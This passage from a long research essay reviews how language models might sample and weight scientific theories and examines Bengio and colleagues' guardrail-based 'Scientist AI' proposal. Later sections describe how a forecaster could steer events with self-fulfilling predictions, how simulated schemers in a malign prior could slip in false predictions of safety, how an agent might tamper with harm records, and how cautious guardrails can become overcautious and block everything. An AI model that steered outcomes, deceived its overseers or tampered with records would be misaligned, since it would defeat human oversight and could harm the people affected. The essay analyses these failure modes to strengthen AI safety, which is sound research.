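Rare theories would still be difficult to check, because a theory with a prior of 1% would be the true one in only about ten of 1,000 repetitions. If the theories come from a language model, most will also be conventional, so the test would mainly measure how well the sampler recovers conventional theories from simulated data. The sampler could perform much worse on real data that no conventional theory explains.

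### Theories nobody has conceived

These tests can include only theories that come from people or the prior. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the theories under consideration is true.

The difficulty is its likelihood. In the fish example, suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1 and the priors of the three named theories shrink by a tenth to make room. The catch-all's posterior then depends on how probable the fish data would be if none of the three were true:

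| Likelihood under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 21% |

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in 1990 that nobody can know this likelihood without predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing only the theories we have. That is enough for choosing between the leak and the heat wave, because the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on the catch-all. But a guardrail needs the overall probability of harm. If the catch-all has a posterior of 21% and could imply any probability of further deaths, the forecast could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.54.

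Poor predictions can indicate that a theory is missing. If data as strange as those observed would be rare under every named theory, the catch-all should get more weight. But a good fit doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, because an unknown theory might fit just as well.

Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had while failing to conceive of others that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. For example, Darwin explained heredity by proposing that cells throughout a parent's body shed particles that pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin failed to grasp the alternative that parents and offspring are alike because both develop from the same inherited material. Critics reply that science now has far more researchers and better methods, so past failures may be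 a poor guide to the present.

A language model could help find theories by combining ideas from fields whose researchers rarely read one another's work, and it can write many more candidates than a person can. But its training text mostly records theories that people have already conceived, and seeding it with human theories adds more of these. Its prior may also give an unfamiliar theory so little probability that even a sampler that matched its target distribution exactly would almost never write it. In that case, training the sampler to match the target more closely won't help.

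Researchers could study this in a limited way using historical cases. For example, they could give a model trained only on old text the evidence about heredity that was available to Darwin, and check whether it ever writes the explanation he missed. Success would be impressive if the training text contained no hint of the answer. Failure would be harder to interpret, because such a model would have much less training data than current ones and might be unable to develop a new theory even when the evidence supports it.

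## Are predictions from sampled theories calibrated against the world?

A sampler that matches its target perfectly can still make bad forecasts, so its forecasts also need to be compared with what happens. Several recent systems predict from multiple hypotheses at once. They all prompt an existing language model to write the hypotheses, and most then weight each one by how well it fits the data. None of them trains the model to sample in proportion to a posterior, so their results can show whether weighted theories predict well, but not whether GFlowNet training would produce the right weights.

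### Ten written hypotheses and a weighted vote

The closest available test for theories in ordinary language comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their method keeps ten hypotheses, which the model Llama 3 70B writes and revises. The version that did best overall works as follows:

1. The model writes ten hypotheses after seeing a first batch of examples, using a different sampling temperature each time.
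2. At each of 20 steps, ten examples enter a buffer that holds the latest 40.
3. The model uses each hypothesis to predict every example in the buffer. The hits and misses, or the squared errors, give the hypothesis a likelihood.
4. Each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to exp(log-likelihood ÷ β). The constant β falls from 10 to 1, so one extra mistake on a yes-or-no task divides the weight by 1.3 at the start and by 19 at the end.
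5. If 1 ÷ (the sum of the squared weights) falls below 5, a few hypotheses have most of the weight. The method then draws ten hypotheses from the current set in proportion to their weights, so good ones appear several times and bad ones disappear. All ten start again with equal weights.
6. The model rewrites every hypothesis after seeing its mistakes. A low temperature keeps the changes small for the better half, and a higher one encourages new ideas for the rest.

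The forecast is the weighted average of the ten predictions or, for classification, a weighted vote. This procedure is a form of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). The Metropolis–Hastings (MH) version accepts or rejects each hypothesis's revision separately and weights all ten equally.

Zhang and colleagues tried both on seven small problems with 100 training examples each. The baseline was verbalized machine learning, which revises a single hypothesis and accepts every revision. The table gives mean squared error (lower is better) for the first three problems and percentage accuracy for the others.

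| Problem | One baseline run | Five runs combined | Best of five runs | MH | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 8.68 | 4.54 | 5.87 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Polynomial | 74.77 | 28.31 | 4.44 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
| Sine curve | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Two clusters | 80.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Two circles | 97.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Is the sum even? | 87.2 | 67.2 | 100 | 90.6 | 100 |
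| Is there a zero? | 78.3 | 91.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Picking the best of five runs requires knowing the test answers, so nobody could do it in practice. The even-sum problem shows why weights matter. At least one of the five baseline runs always found the correct rule, but the wrong rules outvoted it, whereas SMC gave the correct rule nearly all the weight.

The results come from three runs per problem and vary widely. On the even-sum problem, MH with ten hypotheses scored 90.6% in the main experiment, 97.2% in a test of the rejection step and 75.6% in a test of how many hypotheses to keep. Removing the rejection step lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%, which Zhang and colleagues take as proof that the step is important. But that 22.2-point drop is barely larger than the 21.6-point gap between repeats of the full method. With or without the rejection step, MH also took about 15 times as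 long as one baseline run.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the weights are good probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues report no calibration score. They do count the test cases on which the ten hypotheses disagree. On three problems, SMC's hypotheses always agreed and were always right, which is reassuring but can't show whether a stated probability of 70% would be accurate. On the even-sum problem, the MH hypotheses disagreed on 62 of 180 test cases, and their vote was wrong on 17. Disagreement would be a useful warning if those 17 cases were among the 62, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they were.

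The polynomial results suggest overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues report the spread of the weights for only one SMC run, in which a single hypothesis ended with nearly all the weight. The likelihood assumes a noise variance of 1, so a 90% interval would extend 1.64 on either side of that hypothesis's prediction. But the average squared error was 3.10. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval would contain only about 65% of the true values.

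One cause may be that SMC counts some data more than once. A hypothesis with a high weight gets extra copies in step 5, and each copy can then gain weight at the next step from mostly the same examples. Only 10 of the 40 examples in the buffer change between steps. The final weights were also computed for the hypotheses before their last revision.

### Rules that change after each experiment

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues weight rules more carefully in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). When GPT-4 Turbo proposes a rule, their method divides the rule's weight by the probability that the model would propose it, so a rule gets no extra weight for being a likely proposal. They prove that the weights are correct on average over many runs, although a single run with a few rules can be far off. The method again only prompts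 the model, which revises the worst rules and leaves the best unchanged.

The main test was Zendo, a game in which a player builds scenes from colored blocks and learns whether each scene obeys a hidden rule. After one example and seven experiments, the player judges eight new scenes. One version of the system considers only hard rules, which must fit every observation, and another allows fuzzy rules with exceptions. The score is the probability given to the correct answer, summed over the eight scenes. The version with hard rules scored 6.55 and the version with fuzzy rules scored 5.35, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model that played the game directly. The best earlier method, which processes all the observations at once and then refines its rules, scored 6.18.

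This score rewards overconfidence. If a system should be 70% sure that a scene obeys the rule, stating 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while stating 1 scores 0.70. Hard rules produce more extreme probabilities, so part of their lead may come from this. A logarithmic score would penalize them heavily for being certain and wrong. When the researchers used one to compare the systems with people's judgments, the order reversed, with a total log-likelihood of −1,479 for fuzzy rules and −5,210 for hard ones. People's judgments are often wrong, so this doesn't settle which version is better calibrated about the true rules.

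There is better evidence that the weights contain useful information. The system can use them to choose the experiment that should best distinguish its current rules. With hard rules, this gave a score of 6.55, compared with 5.84 for random experiments and 4.72 when the language model chose them unaided. But weights that are good enough for choosing experiments can still be too extreme for forecasting.

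A small pool of hypotheses also makes the answer depend on the order of the data. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which people see numbers from a hidden category. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that answer when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system made the same mistakes, and cutting its pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 reproduced the stronger effect seen in distracted people. Although this is a success for a model of human thinking, it is a fault in a theory generator, because the exact posterior would be the same in either order.

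### Laws that a computer can fit

Theories written as equations are easier to weight. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, has a language model propose scientific laws as code, while ordinary numerical software fits the unknown constants and computes the weights. In the simpler tests, the weight of a law is proportional to exp(−BIC ÷ 2), where

BIC = (number of constants) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × (best log-likelihood)

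With 25 observations, each extra constant divides a law's weight by 5, so adding one helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset that penalty. The system picks experiments for which the leading laws predict different results. If even the best law predicts badly, the system prompts the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for new laws.

Murphy tested the agent on simulated enzyme reactions, virtual diabetes patients and simulated neurons. The agent generally needed fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than the alternatives, including a language model that predicted outcomes directly from the same data. In one reaction, the law that the system eventually favored entered the pool only after 15 observations, and the error then fell sharply. Until then, the system gave that law no weight, however confident it was in the laws it already had.

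The agent can also prefer a wrong law. After 15 observations of a reaction whose rate rises as a power of the concentration, it favored a law in which the rate levels off. Its error was 0.115, more than twice Murphy's passing threshold of 0.05, while a competing system's power law had an error of 0.018. In the chemistry tests, the agent predicts from its top law alone, so it discards the uncertainty about which law is right.

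In the neuron tests, laws that included random noise predicted much better than deterministic ones, because real neurons fire somewhat irregularly, as does Murphy's simulator. In one example, the normalized error was 0.38 for a law with noise and 7.41 for a deterministic one, which produced a single fixed pattern of spikes. But Murphy mostly scores the average prediction, which can be accurate even when the stated uncertainty around it is far too small.

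*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes laws, and the system computes each law's evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the possible values of the law's constants. Across four sets of simulated problems, the system predicted better than direct prompting and found the exact form of the law more often than its main competitor. The researchers hid the variable names, which makes it harder for the model to recognize a textbook problem.

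One of their experiments comes close to a calibration test. They put the true law in a pool with 11 alternatives from the language model and gave every method the same 20 observations. Choosing the law with the most evidence identified the true one in 84.8% of runs, compared with 79.3% when the language model chose. Choosing by evidence raised the success rate from 18.5% to 63.0% on ecological and statistical problems, but lowered it from 90.0% to 78.6% on altered laws of physics. Choosing by evidence and averaging over the constants also cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from direct prompting.

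Comparing the 84.8% with the average weight of the winning law would test calibration. An average weight of about 0.85 would be right on average, but at 0.99 the system would be badly overconfident, even though it would choose the same laws. There is reason to expect some overconfidence because, in two of the four sets, repeating an experiment returns exactly the same noise, while the calculation treats each repetition as independent evidence.

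Both systems resemble the 2026 Scientist AI design more than the 2025 one, because the language model only proposes laws and something else assigns their probabilities. Yuh and colleagues give every law in the pool the same prior, and Murphy does so by default, so how often the language model writes a law doesn't directly affect that law's weight.

### Theories from papers, judged by later papers

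Most scientific theories are not equations that anyone can test in a simulator. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system that generated 2,856 theories about artificial intelligence and language processing from 13,744 papers. For each query, the system finds up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results and prompts GPT-4.1 to write theories. Each theory contains one or more laws and the conditions under which they should hold. The system neither trains the model to sample from a posterior nor reweights the resulting theories.

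Jansen and colleagues used papers available up to June 2025 and checked the laws against papers from the following six months. A language model derived about five predictions from each law, with explicit criteria for what would support or contradict each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the experiments in 4,554 later papers supported or contradicted each prediction. Half the theories came from a prompt that asked for accuracy and half from one that asked for novelty. In each half, some theories were based on the papers and others only on the model's memory.

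| | Accuracy, memory only | Accuracy, with papers | Novelty, memory only | Novelty, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that a later paper tested | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Support among tested predictions | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Model's own estimate that the law is true | 79% | 83% | 67% | 76% |

Reading the papers clearly helped, especially with novel theories. But the last two rows show that the model's confidence hardly differed between safe and risky theories. It was slightly too cautious about the safe ones and much too confident about the risky ones, which scientists would most want a generator to find.

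Even the good match for safe theories is weak evidence of calibration, because the averages could match even if the model gave its best and worst laws the same probability. The tested laws may also differ from the untested ones. Among the novel theories that used papers, 84% of the laws had no relevant later result. If each law is simply true or false and 61% of the tested ones are true, the share of all the laws that are true could be anywhere from 10% to 94%. Jansen and colleagues point out that negative results often go unpublished, which makes contradicting evidence harder to find.

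A theory can also have a low posterior even when its predictions are well supported, because other theories may make the same predictions. Suppose one theory says search results help a language model because they contain fresher facts, and another says they help because the model has to recall less from memory. Both predict that search results improve answers, so ten papers that find an improvement support both equally and leave their relative probability unchanged. Theorizer would give both the highest score. A language model's plausibility rating of 8 out of 10 is likewise not an estimate that 80% of such theories are true.

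### A guarantee that needs no calibrated model

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of assurance. It takes an unreliable score and uses cases with known answers to choose a cutoff that keeps errors below a target rate. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, apply the idea to whole responses from a language model. A second model rates each claim in a response between 0 and 1, assuming the previous claims are true, and the product of the ratings is the response's score. The system then samples from

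new probability ∝ original probability × (1 if the score is at least τ, otherwise 0)

This posterior is the model's distribution conditioned on giving a high-scoring answer, not the probability of a theory given data. The method filters samples from an existing model without retraining it. It also gives "I don't know" a fixed share of the original probability, 10% in the experiments, so that some acceptable response always remains.

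To choose τ, the researchers draw several responses to each of n prompts and label the errors. For each prompt, they compute the error rate among the responses that survive the cutoff, counting an abstention as correct. They then pick the lowest τ for which

(sum of the n error rates + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target error rate

The actual calculation raises some of the error rates slightly so that they never increase as τ rises. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new prompt, so a 5% target would require at least 19 labeled prompts even if the system made no errors.

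The guarantee holds however bad the ratings are. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, error rates stayed within their targets. But the guarantee covers the average over all prompts, including those on which the system abstains. A system with a 10% error target could therefore abstain on half the prompts and be wrong on 20% of the ones it answers. The guarantee also assumes that the new prompt is exchangeable with the labeled ones, which roughly means it could equally well have been one of them.

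That assumption is hard to defend for new scientific theories. The labeled cases would have to be questions that science has already settled, and those may well be easier than the open ones. For a guardrail, the most important forecasts concern situations with few precedents. Even with a guarantee about how often responses contain errors, a user wouldn't know whether to give a particular theory a probability of 0.3 or 0.6.

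### An experiment with hidden laws

Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each trained language models toward a target distribution, but neither group compared how often the models sampled particular scientific theories with how often those theories, or their predictions, turned out to be right. An experiment to make this comparison would need two parts, one with known laws and one with real science.

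The first part could use a game like Zendo with a list of, say, 5,000 rules, each with an English description and a program. A computer would draw a rule from a stated prior and generate observations with a known amount of noise. With so few rules, it could calculate the exact posterior. It would repeat this for a thousand games. The sampler's training would exclude some kinds of rule, such as those that involve counting. The same games would also allow simulation-based calibration.

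Four methods would then forecast new observations, using the same language model and comparable computing budgets:

| Method | Source of the probability |
|---|---|
| Direct question | The model states a probability for the outcome |
| Repeated prompting | Each explanation the model writes gets an equal vote |
| Reweighted samples | The same explanations, weighted by prior and likelihood and corrected for how readily the model proposes them |
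| Trained sampler | Each explanation from a GFlowNet-trained model gets an equal vote |

If the true rules are drawn from the stated prior, the exact posterior is calibrated by construction, so any systematic miscalibration comes from the method. A second set of games would use rules from outside the list, so that even the exact posterior over the listed rules would be wrong. This would show how much worse the forecasts get and whether any method gives a warning. Comparing the two sets would distinguish errors caused by a bad sampler from errors caused by a bad set of theories, which real data seldom allow.

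### An experiment with real results

For the second part, researchers would give the same four methods the literature up to a cutoff date and ask about results published afterwards. The language model's training must also end before that date. Each method would record its theories and probabilities in advance. The questions should come from preregistered studies, such as clinical trials, whose results are supposed to be published whichever way they turn out. That would reduce the bias toward positive findings that affects Theorizer's test. Where possible, the questions should also be ones on which the leading theories disagree.

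No single measure is enough to judge the forecasts:

- **Log score.** This is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief, so it doesn't reward the overconfidence that Zendo's score does.
- **Reliability curve.** One groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the events in each group occurred. A forecaster who always states the overall average can look perfect on this measure, so it needs the log score beside it.
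- **Interval coverage.** For numerical results, 90% intervals should contain the truth about 90% of the time. Among methods that achieve this, the one with the narrowest intervals is best.
- **Share of later-accepted theories sampled.** For questions that scientists have since settled, one checks whether the accepted theory appears among a fixed number of samples. The number must be fixed, because a generator that writes enough theories will eventually include almost anything.

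The experiment would have to be large. In the fish example, the exact forecast of further deaths was 0.42, and a sampler that left out the leak gave 0.27. If the true chance is 0.42, the exact forecast scores only 0.05 nats per lake better on average. The experiment would need about 160 independent lakes for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Five predictions from one law aren't five independent cases, since they may all fail for the same reason. Accepted theories would be even scarcer, because science can take years to settle a question.

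The evidence would favor trained samplers if they came close to the exact posterior on unfamiliar kinds of rule and then predicted real results better than asking a model directly. Their advantage should be largest where several theories still fit the data. Generating a high share of later-accepted theories would also count in their favor, particularly if they had given those theories sensible probabilities while they were still unpopular.

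If a trained sampler did well in the game but badly on real results, that would suggest a faulty prior or likelihood, and more GFlowNet training wouldn't help. If it did badly in the game too, the training would be at fault. If it only matched the reweighted samples, training would have made sampling faster without improving the forecasts, and the simpler method would be enough wherever speed doesn't matter. The whole approach would be undermined most if asking the language model directly gave forecasts just as good as those from any set of theories, even when the theories disagree. Sampled theories could still help people understand a forecast or design an experiment, but there would be little reason to average over them to get the probability.

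## Would calibrated sampling make the theory generator safe?

Bengio and colleagues want safer AI as well as better forecasts. They argue that a sampler trained only to fit a fixed dataset gets no signal from the effects of its outputs, so training doesn't reward it for steering the world. They also argue that averaging over all plausible theories keeps the system from becoming confident in a wrong one. In their proposal, a guardrail can then block any action for which the average, or even one plausible theory, gives too high a probability of harm.

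### The theory that predicts a disaster

Suppose an AI agent proposes treating the lake with a chemical, and three theories about the water remain plausible. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The average probability of harm is 0.099, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the treatment. A forecaster who used only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.01, and the guardrail would allow the treatment.

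If the sampler never writes C, it divides its outputs between A and B, and the guardrail also gets a risk estimate of 0.01 and allows the treatment. That estimate is too low by a factor of ten, even though the sampler's hypothesis coverage is 0.9.

In general, if the missing theories hold a share m of the posterior, the correct average could be as high as

(1 − m) × estimate + m

because all of them might predict certain harm. With an estimate of 0.01, this stays within the 5% threshold only if m is at most about 4%. For a catastrophe that people would accept only at odds of one in a million, the sampler would need hypothesis coverage of at least 99.9999%. Nobody could confirm such a figure from the sampler's own outputs, since these can't reveal what is missing. In the 2026 design, the Predictor can make up for an omission, but only where its direct estimates are already good.

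### Going by the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, examine a more cautious rule than averaging. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the members vote, the others may outvote the one who is right. Going by whichever member predicts the most harm would be safe, but then anyone with a far-fetched fear could stop everything. Their compromise weighs each prediction of harm by the theory's plausibility:

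cautious theory = the theory with the largest posterior × probability of harm

In the example this is C. They prove that, after enough observations,

true probability of harm ≤ probability of harm under the cautious theory

The proof assumes that the list of theories is countable, that the true theory is on it with a prior above zero, that no two theories give identical predictions, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. It doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

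The cautious rule can block an action that averaging would allow. If C's posterior fell to 0.04, the average would drop to about 0.046, just under the threshold. But C would still have the largest product of posterior and harm probability, 0.036, so the cautious rule would use C's harm probability of 0.9 and block the action.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues build a set of candidate theories by going from the most to the least probable and keeping each theory whose posterior is at least α times the running total of posteriors. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set. In the example, setting α to 0.05 keeps C and gives a bound of 0.9, while setting it to 0.2 drops C and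 gives a bound of 0.01.

The choice of α is therefore critical, as a simulated game showed. An agent chose among ten levers up to 25 times, and a payout that was too high caused an explosion that killed the agent and ended the game. One of 1,024 equally probable hidden rules determined the average payouts. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Averaging prevented all deaths at strict thresholds but not at looser ones. Even a guardrail given the hidden rule let the agent die often at a 10% threshold, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

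A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005. The requirement would be far stricter for realistic theories. If stating the true theory takes 100 bits, a prior that halves with each bit gives it a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, the set would probably include some contrived theory that predicts disaster whatever the agent does, and the guardrail would block everything. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem.

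They also want to search efficiently for cautious theories, since ordinary sampling would almost never produce one with a tiny posterior. Developers could multiply the GFlowNet reward by the probability of harm that each theory predicts. A perfectly trained sampler would then write C in 91% of its outputs instead of 10%. The guardrail would have to correct for this oversampling before averaging, but C would be much less likely to be missing from its samples.

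This changes how often a sampler writes the theories it can find, but training still has to find them. If C is missing, the cautious theory is A and the bound is 0.01. If the sampler can't write the true theory, that theory effectively has a prior of zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if nobody has conceived of the true theory. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the closest available theories, but these can fit past observations closely and still be wrong about a harm that hasn't happened yet.

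### Accurate forecasts that steer events

Calibration alone doesn't prevent a system from influencing the world, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. In an example from the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. The probability that it moves right equals whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 0.25 and 0.75. The Predictor could steer the marker toward position 5 using only correct forecasts, by announcing 0.75 when the marker is left of 5 and 0.25 when it is right of 5.

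Consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this kind of steering. If a rearrangement of the future leaves the past and the prior unchanged, applying it to a question must not change the answer. Swapping left and right is such a rearrangement in this example, so the probability of a step right from position 3 must equal that of a step left from position −3. The steering Predictor violates this requirement because it gives 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

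The protection is incomplete. The requirement allows steering the marker toward 0 from both sides, because that behavior is its own mirror image. It also depends on the prior, which treats the two directions alike in this example.

The exact posterior is consequence-invariant. So is a useless network that answers 0.5 to every question, but a half-trained network probably isn't. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that nothing in the training process, including the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to release, favor a network because of what its answers would cause. For example, developers may not release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often, because this could select a version that makes its own forecasts come true.

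GFlowNet training can follow this rule because it computes the reward from fixed data, but the rule is easy to break later. If a laboratory kept the generator whose theories its scientists found most persuasive, it would be selecting for persuasiveness, even if training had used only priors and likelihoods.

### How likely is training to produce a dangerous Predictor?

A network could still become dangerous by accident, so Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability of that. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. At every step of training,

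probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Untrained, randomly initialized Predictors can be sorted into bands with nearly the same loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the bound is one in 10,000. If C_bad is instead a million, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

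After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be larger. Showing that both factors are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. For example, to harm 100 users, a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

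Bengio and colleagues offer this estimate only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate is so small almost entirely because it treats errors as independent. Neural networks generalize, so one misconception can produce thousands of similar errors. If 1% of Predictors had a misconception that made them misjudge all 10,000 messages, the dangerous fraction would be 1%.

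A missing theory can have this effect, because a system that never considers C may underestimate the danger of every action for which C matters. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument excludes honest but uncoordinated mistakes, such as those due to too little data or computing power. The errors caused by a missing theory are also honest, but they are all in the same direction. If they added enough harm, the Predictor would be dangerous under the formal definition, but the argument that such Predictors are rare is weakest in this case.

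The argument for C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing toward harm, so dangerous networks could become concentrated only through an accidental correlation with something training does favor. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on that concentration rather than deriving one from consequence-invariance.

The bound also measures harm by the posterior, not by what actually happens. If the data are so limited that the exact posterior gives C a probability of only 1%, a Predictor that matches the posterior will allow the treatment. If C turned out to be true, the resulting disaster would not violate the bound.

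Small risks can also add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.01, too little to trigger the guardrail. If these increases add, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10 and multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require, as a separate condition, that the exact posterior keep the total risk acceptable when used behind the same guardrail. If it does, a simpler argument shows that the system becomes safe as the Predictor converges to the posterior during training. The two-factor bound covers the period before the Predictor is close enough for that argument to apply.

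Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim about R_shell by searching for dangerous networks within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim. But if testers examined 1,000 random networks from one band and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the networks in that band are dangerous, and even that assumes their tests never miss one.

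LawZero claims in its announcement of the paper that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor, because by this definition its errors make it dangerous. But a guardrail still involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness, as the game with the levers showed.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

A theory generator made from a pretrained language model doesn't meet these conditions as stated. R_shell refers to the networks from which training starts. A pretrained model is a very unusual starting point, since it can already plan, persuade and play characters who deceive. Dangerous networks could be far more common near that point than among random networks, and the argument from many independent errors wouldn't rule this out.

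Whether a model's training used a consequence-dependent signal is easier to assess. Predicting the next word of a fixed text involves no such signal, but training a chatbot on people's ratings does, because it rewards answers for their effect on the raters. A base model, which has had only the first kind of training, is therefore a better candidate than a chatbot. A base model is also a better choice for the fixed model that scores theories in GFlowNet fine-tuning. If the scoring model was trained to please raters, that bias becomes part of the reward, even though the fine-tuning itself uses only fixed data.

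A base model can still acquire goals by imitation, because people write to persuade, to protect themselves and to get what they want. Contextualization is meant to prevent this, but a pretrained model has already learned from the raw text.

Fine-tuning toward a posterior may not remove the problem. An exact sampler writes theories only in proportion to prior times likelihood, and in Hu and colleagues' method, the prior is the probability the pretrained model assigns to the text. If human writers avoid theories that reflect badly on their employers, the prior will give those theories lower probability, and better training will reproduce the avoidance more faithfully.

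Using a separate Predictor to evaluate the theories limits the damage, but a generator can still influence an imperfect Predictor through which statements it supplies. For example, leaving out the leak lowered the fish forecast from 0.42 to 0.29. A generator that tended to omit explanations involving harm would bias a guardrail toward approval without writing anything false.

### Theories about someone behind the data

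A system that considers every theory will also consider theories in which somebody manipulates its observations. Many of these are ordinary and sometimes true, such as the theory that a factory falsified its water tests. A more exotic version has led to a long debate about whether a description-length prior is dangerous. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign", as *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts.

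*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) defines this prior by taking all Turing machines, which are idealized computers, and giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Some short programs might simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere relies on the prior. They might then make their universe output correct predictions until an important question comes up, and then a false one that serves their interests. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a question, in which people ask the system to predict what a person in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year, and the answer influences what they do.

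Data can't rule out the manipulated theory in advance, because the manipulated and honest theories give past observations the same probability. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Whichever theory takes 20 fewer bits to state is about a million times as probable as the other. Which one is favored depends largely on whether describing a universe and its schemers could be shorter than describing the data directly.

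In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he was once skeptical of the argument. He thought that if sound reasoning from the prior implies that we may live in a simulation whose creators interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and it is hardly an attack. He later changed his mind somewhat.

Another dispute is about computing power. Commenters on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* agree that the manipulators would need a more efficient way to make the predictions than the system running them has. One side doubts that such an efficiency gap exists, and the other replies that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

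Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can include a theory about a malicious agent without itself being a malicious agent. If such a theory became probable, it should show up in the system's explanations, and its predictions of harm would make the guardrail more cautious. This reply works for a theory that a hidden enemy is about to do something terrible, but not for one that falsely predicts safety. Suppose an unmanipulated theory has a posterior of 0.04 and gives a dangerous action a 0.9 probability of harm, while a manipulated theory has the remaining 0.96 and gives the action a 0.01 probability of harm. The average is 0.046, so a 5% threshold would allow the action. The cautious rule would still block it, because 0.04 × 0.9 is greater than 0.96 × 0.01.

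The 2024 paper gives a more practical case with the same structure, comparing a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when people record it. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the two. Their predictions differ once an agent can tamper with the records, and a guardrail that uses only the second theory would approve the tampering. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the candidate set and the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt, provided that the theory of actual harm counts tampering as a harm.

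Falsified records are a much more immediate concern than simulated universes for a generator that writes short theories in English. Developers can test whether the generator proposes that records were falsified when the evidence suggests they were.

### Knowledge that never reaches the page

A network may have learned something that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a generator might write that a heat wave killed the fish while its internal computations also represent a leak.

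Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must write down its latent statements and that the Predictor's probabilities for them determine the slower kind of answer. If a written argument doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities should conflict, and training penalizes the conflict.

They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, since some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words. They argue that hidden knowledge would become dangerous only by causing a pattern of wrong answers about harm, and the bound is meant to make such a pattern improbable. If they are right, the problem doesn't have to be solved completely, but the safety case depends even more on R_shell being small.

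With fine-tuned language models, the result depends less on the written theory, because vocabulary and style also affect the likelihoods the models assign. An inspector would therefore learn less from reading the theories than it appears.

### Can a system that doesn't act learn about causes?

Another objection is that passive data can't distinguish causes from correlations. If algae are common in lakes with dead fish, the algae may be killing the fish, or the dead fish may be feeding the algae. Removing the algae from some lakes would help show which theory is right, but observing more lakes won't help if both theories predict the same correlation.

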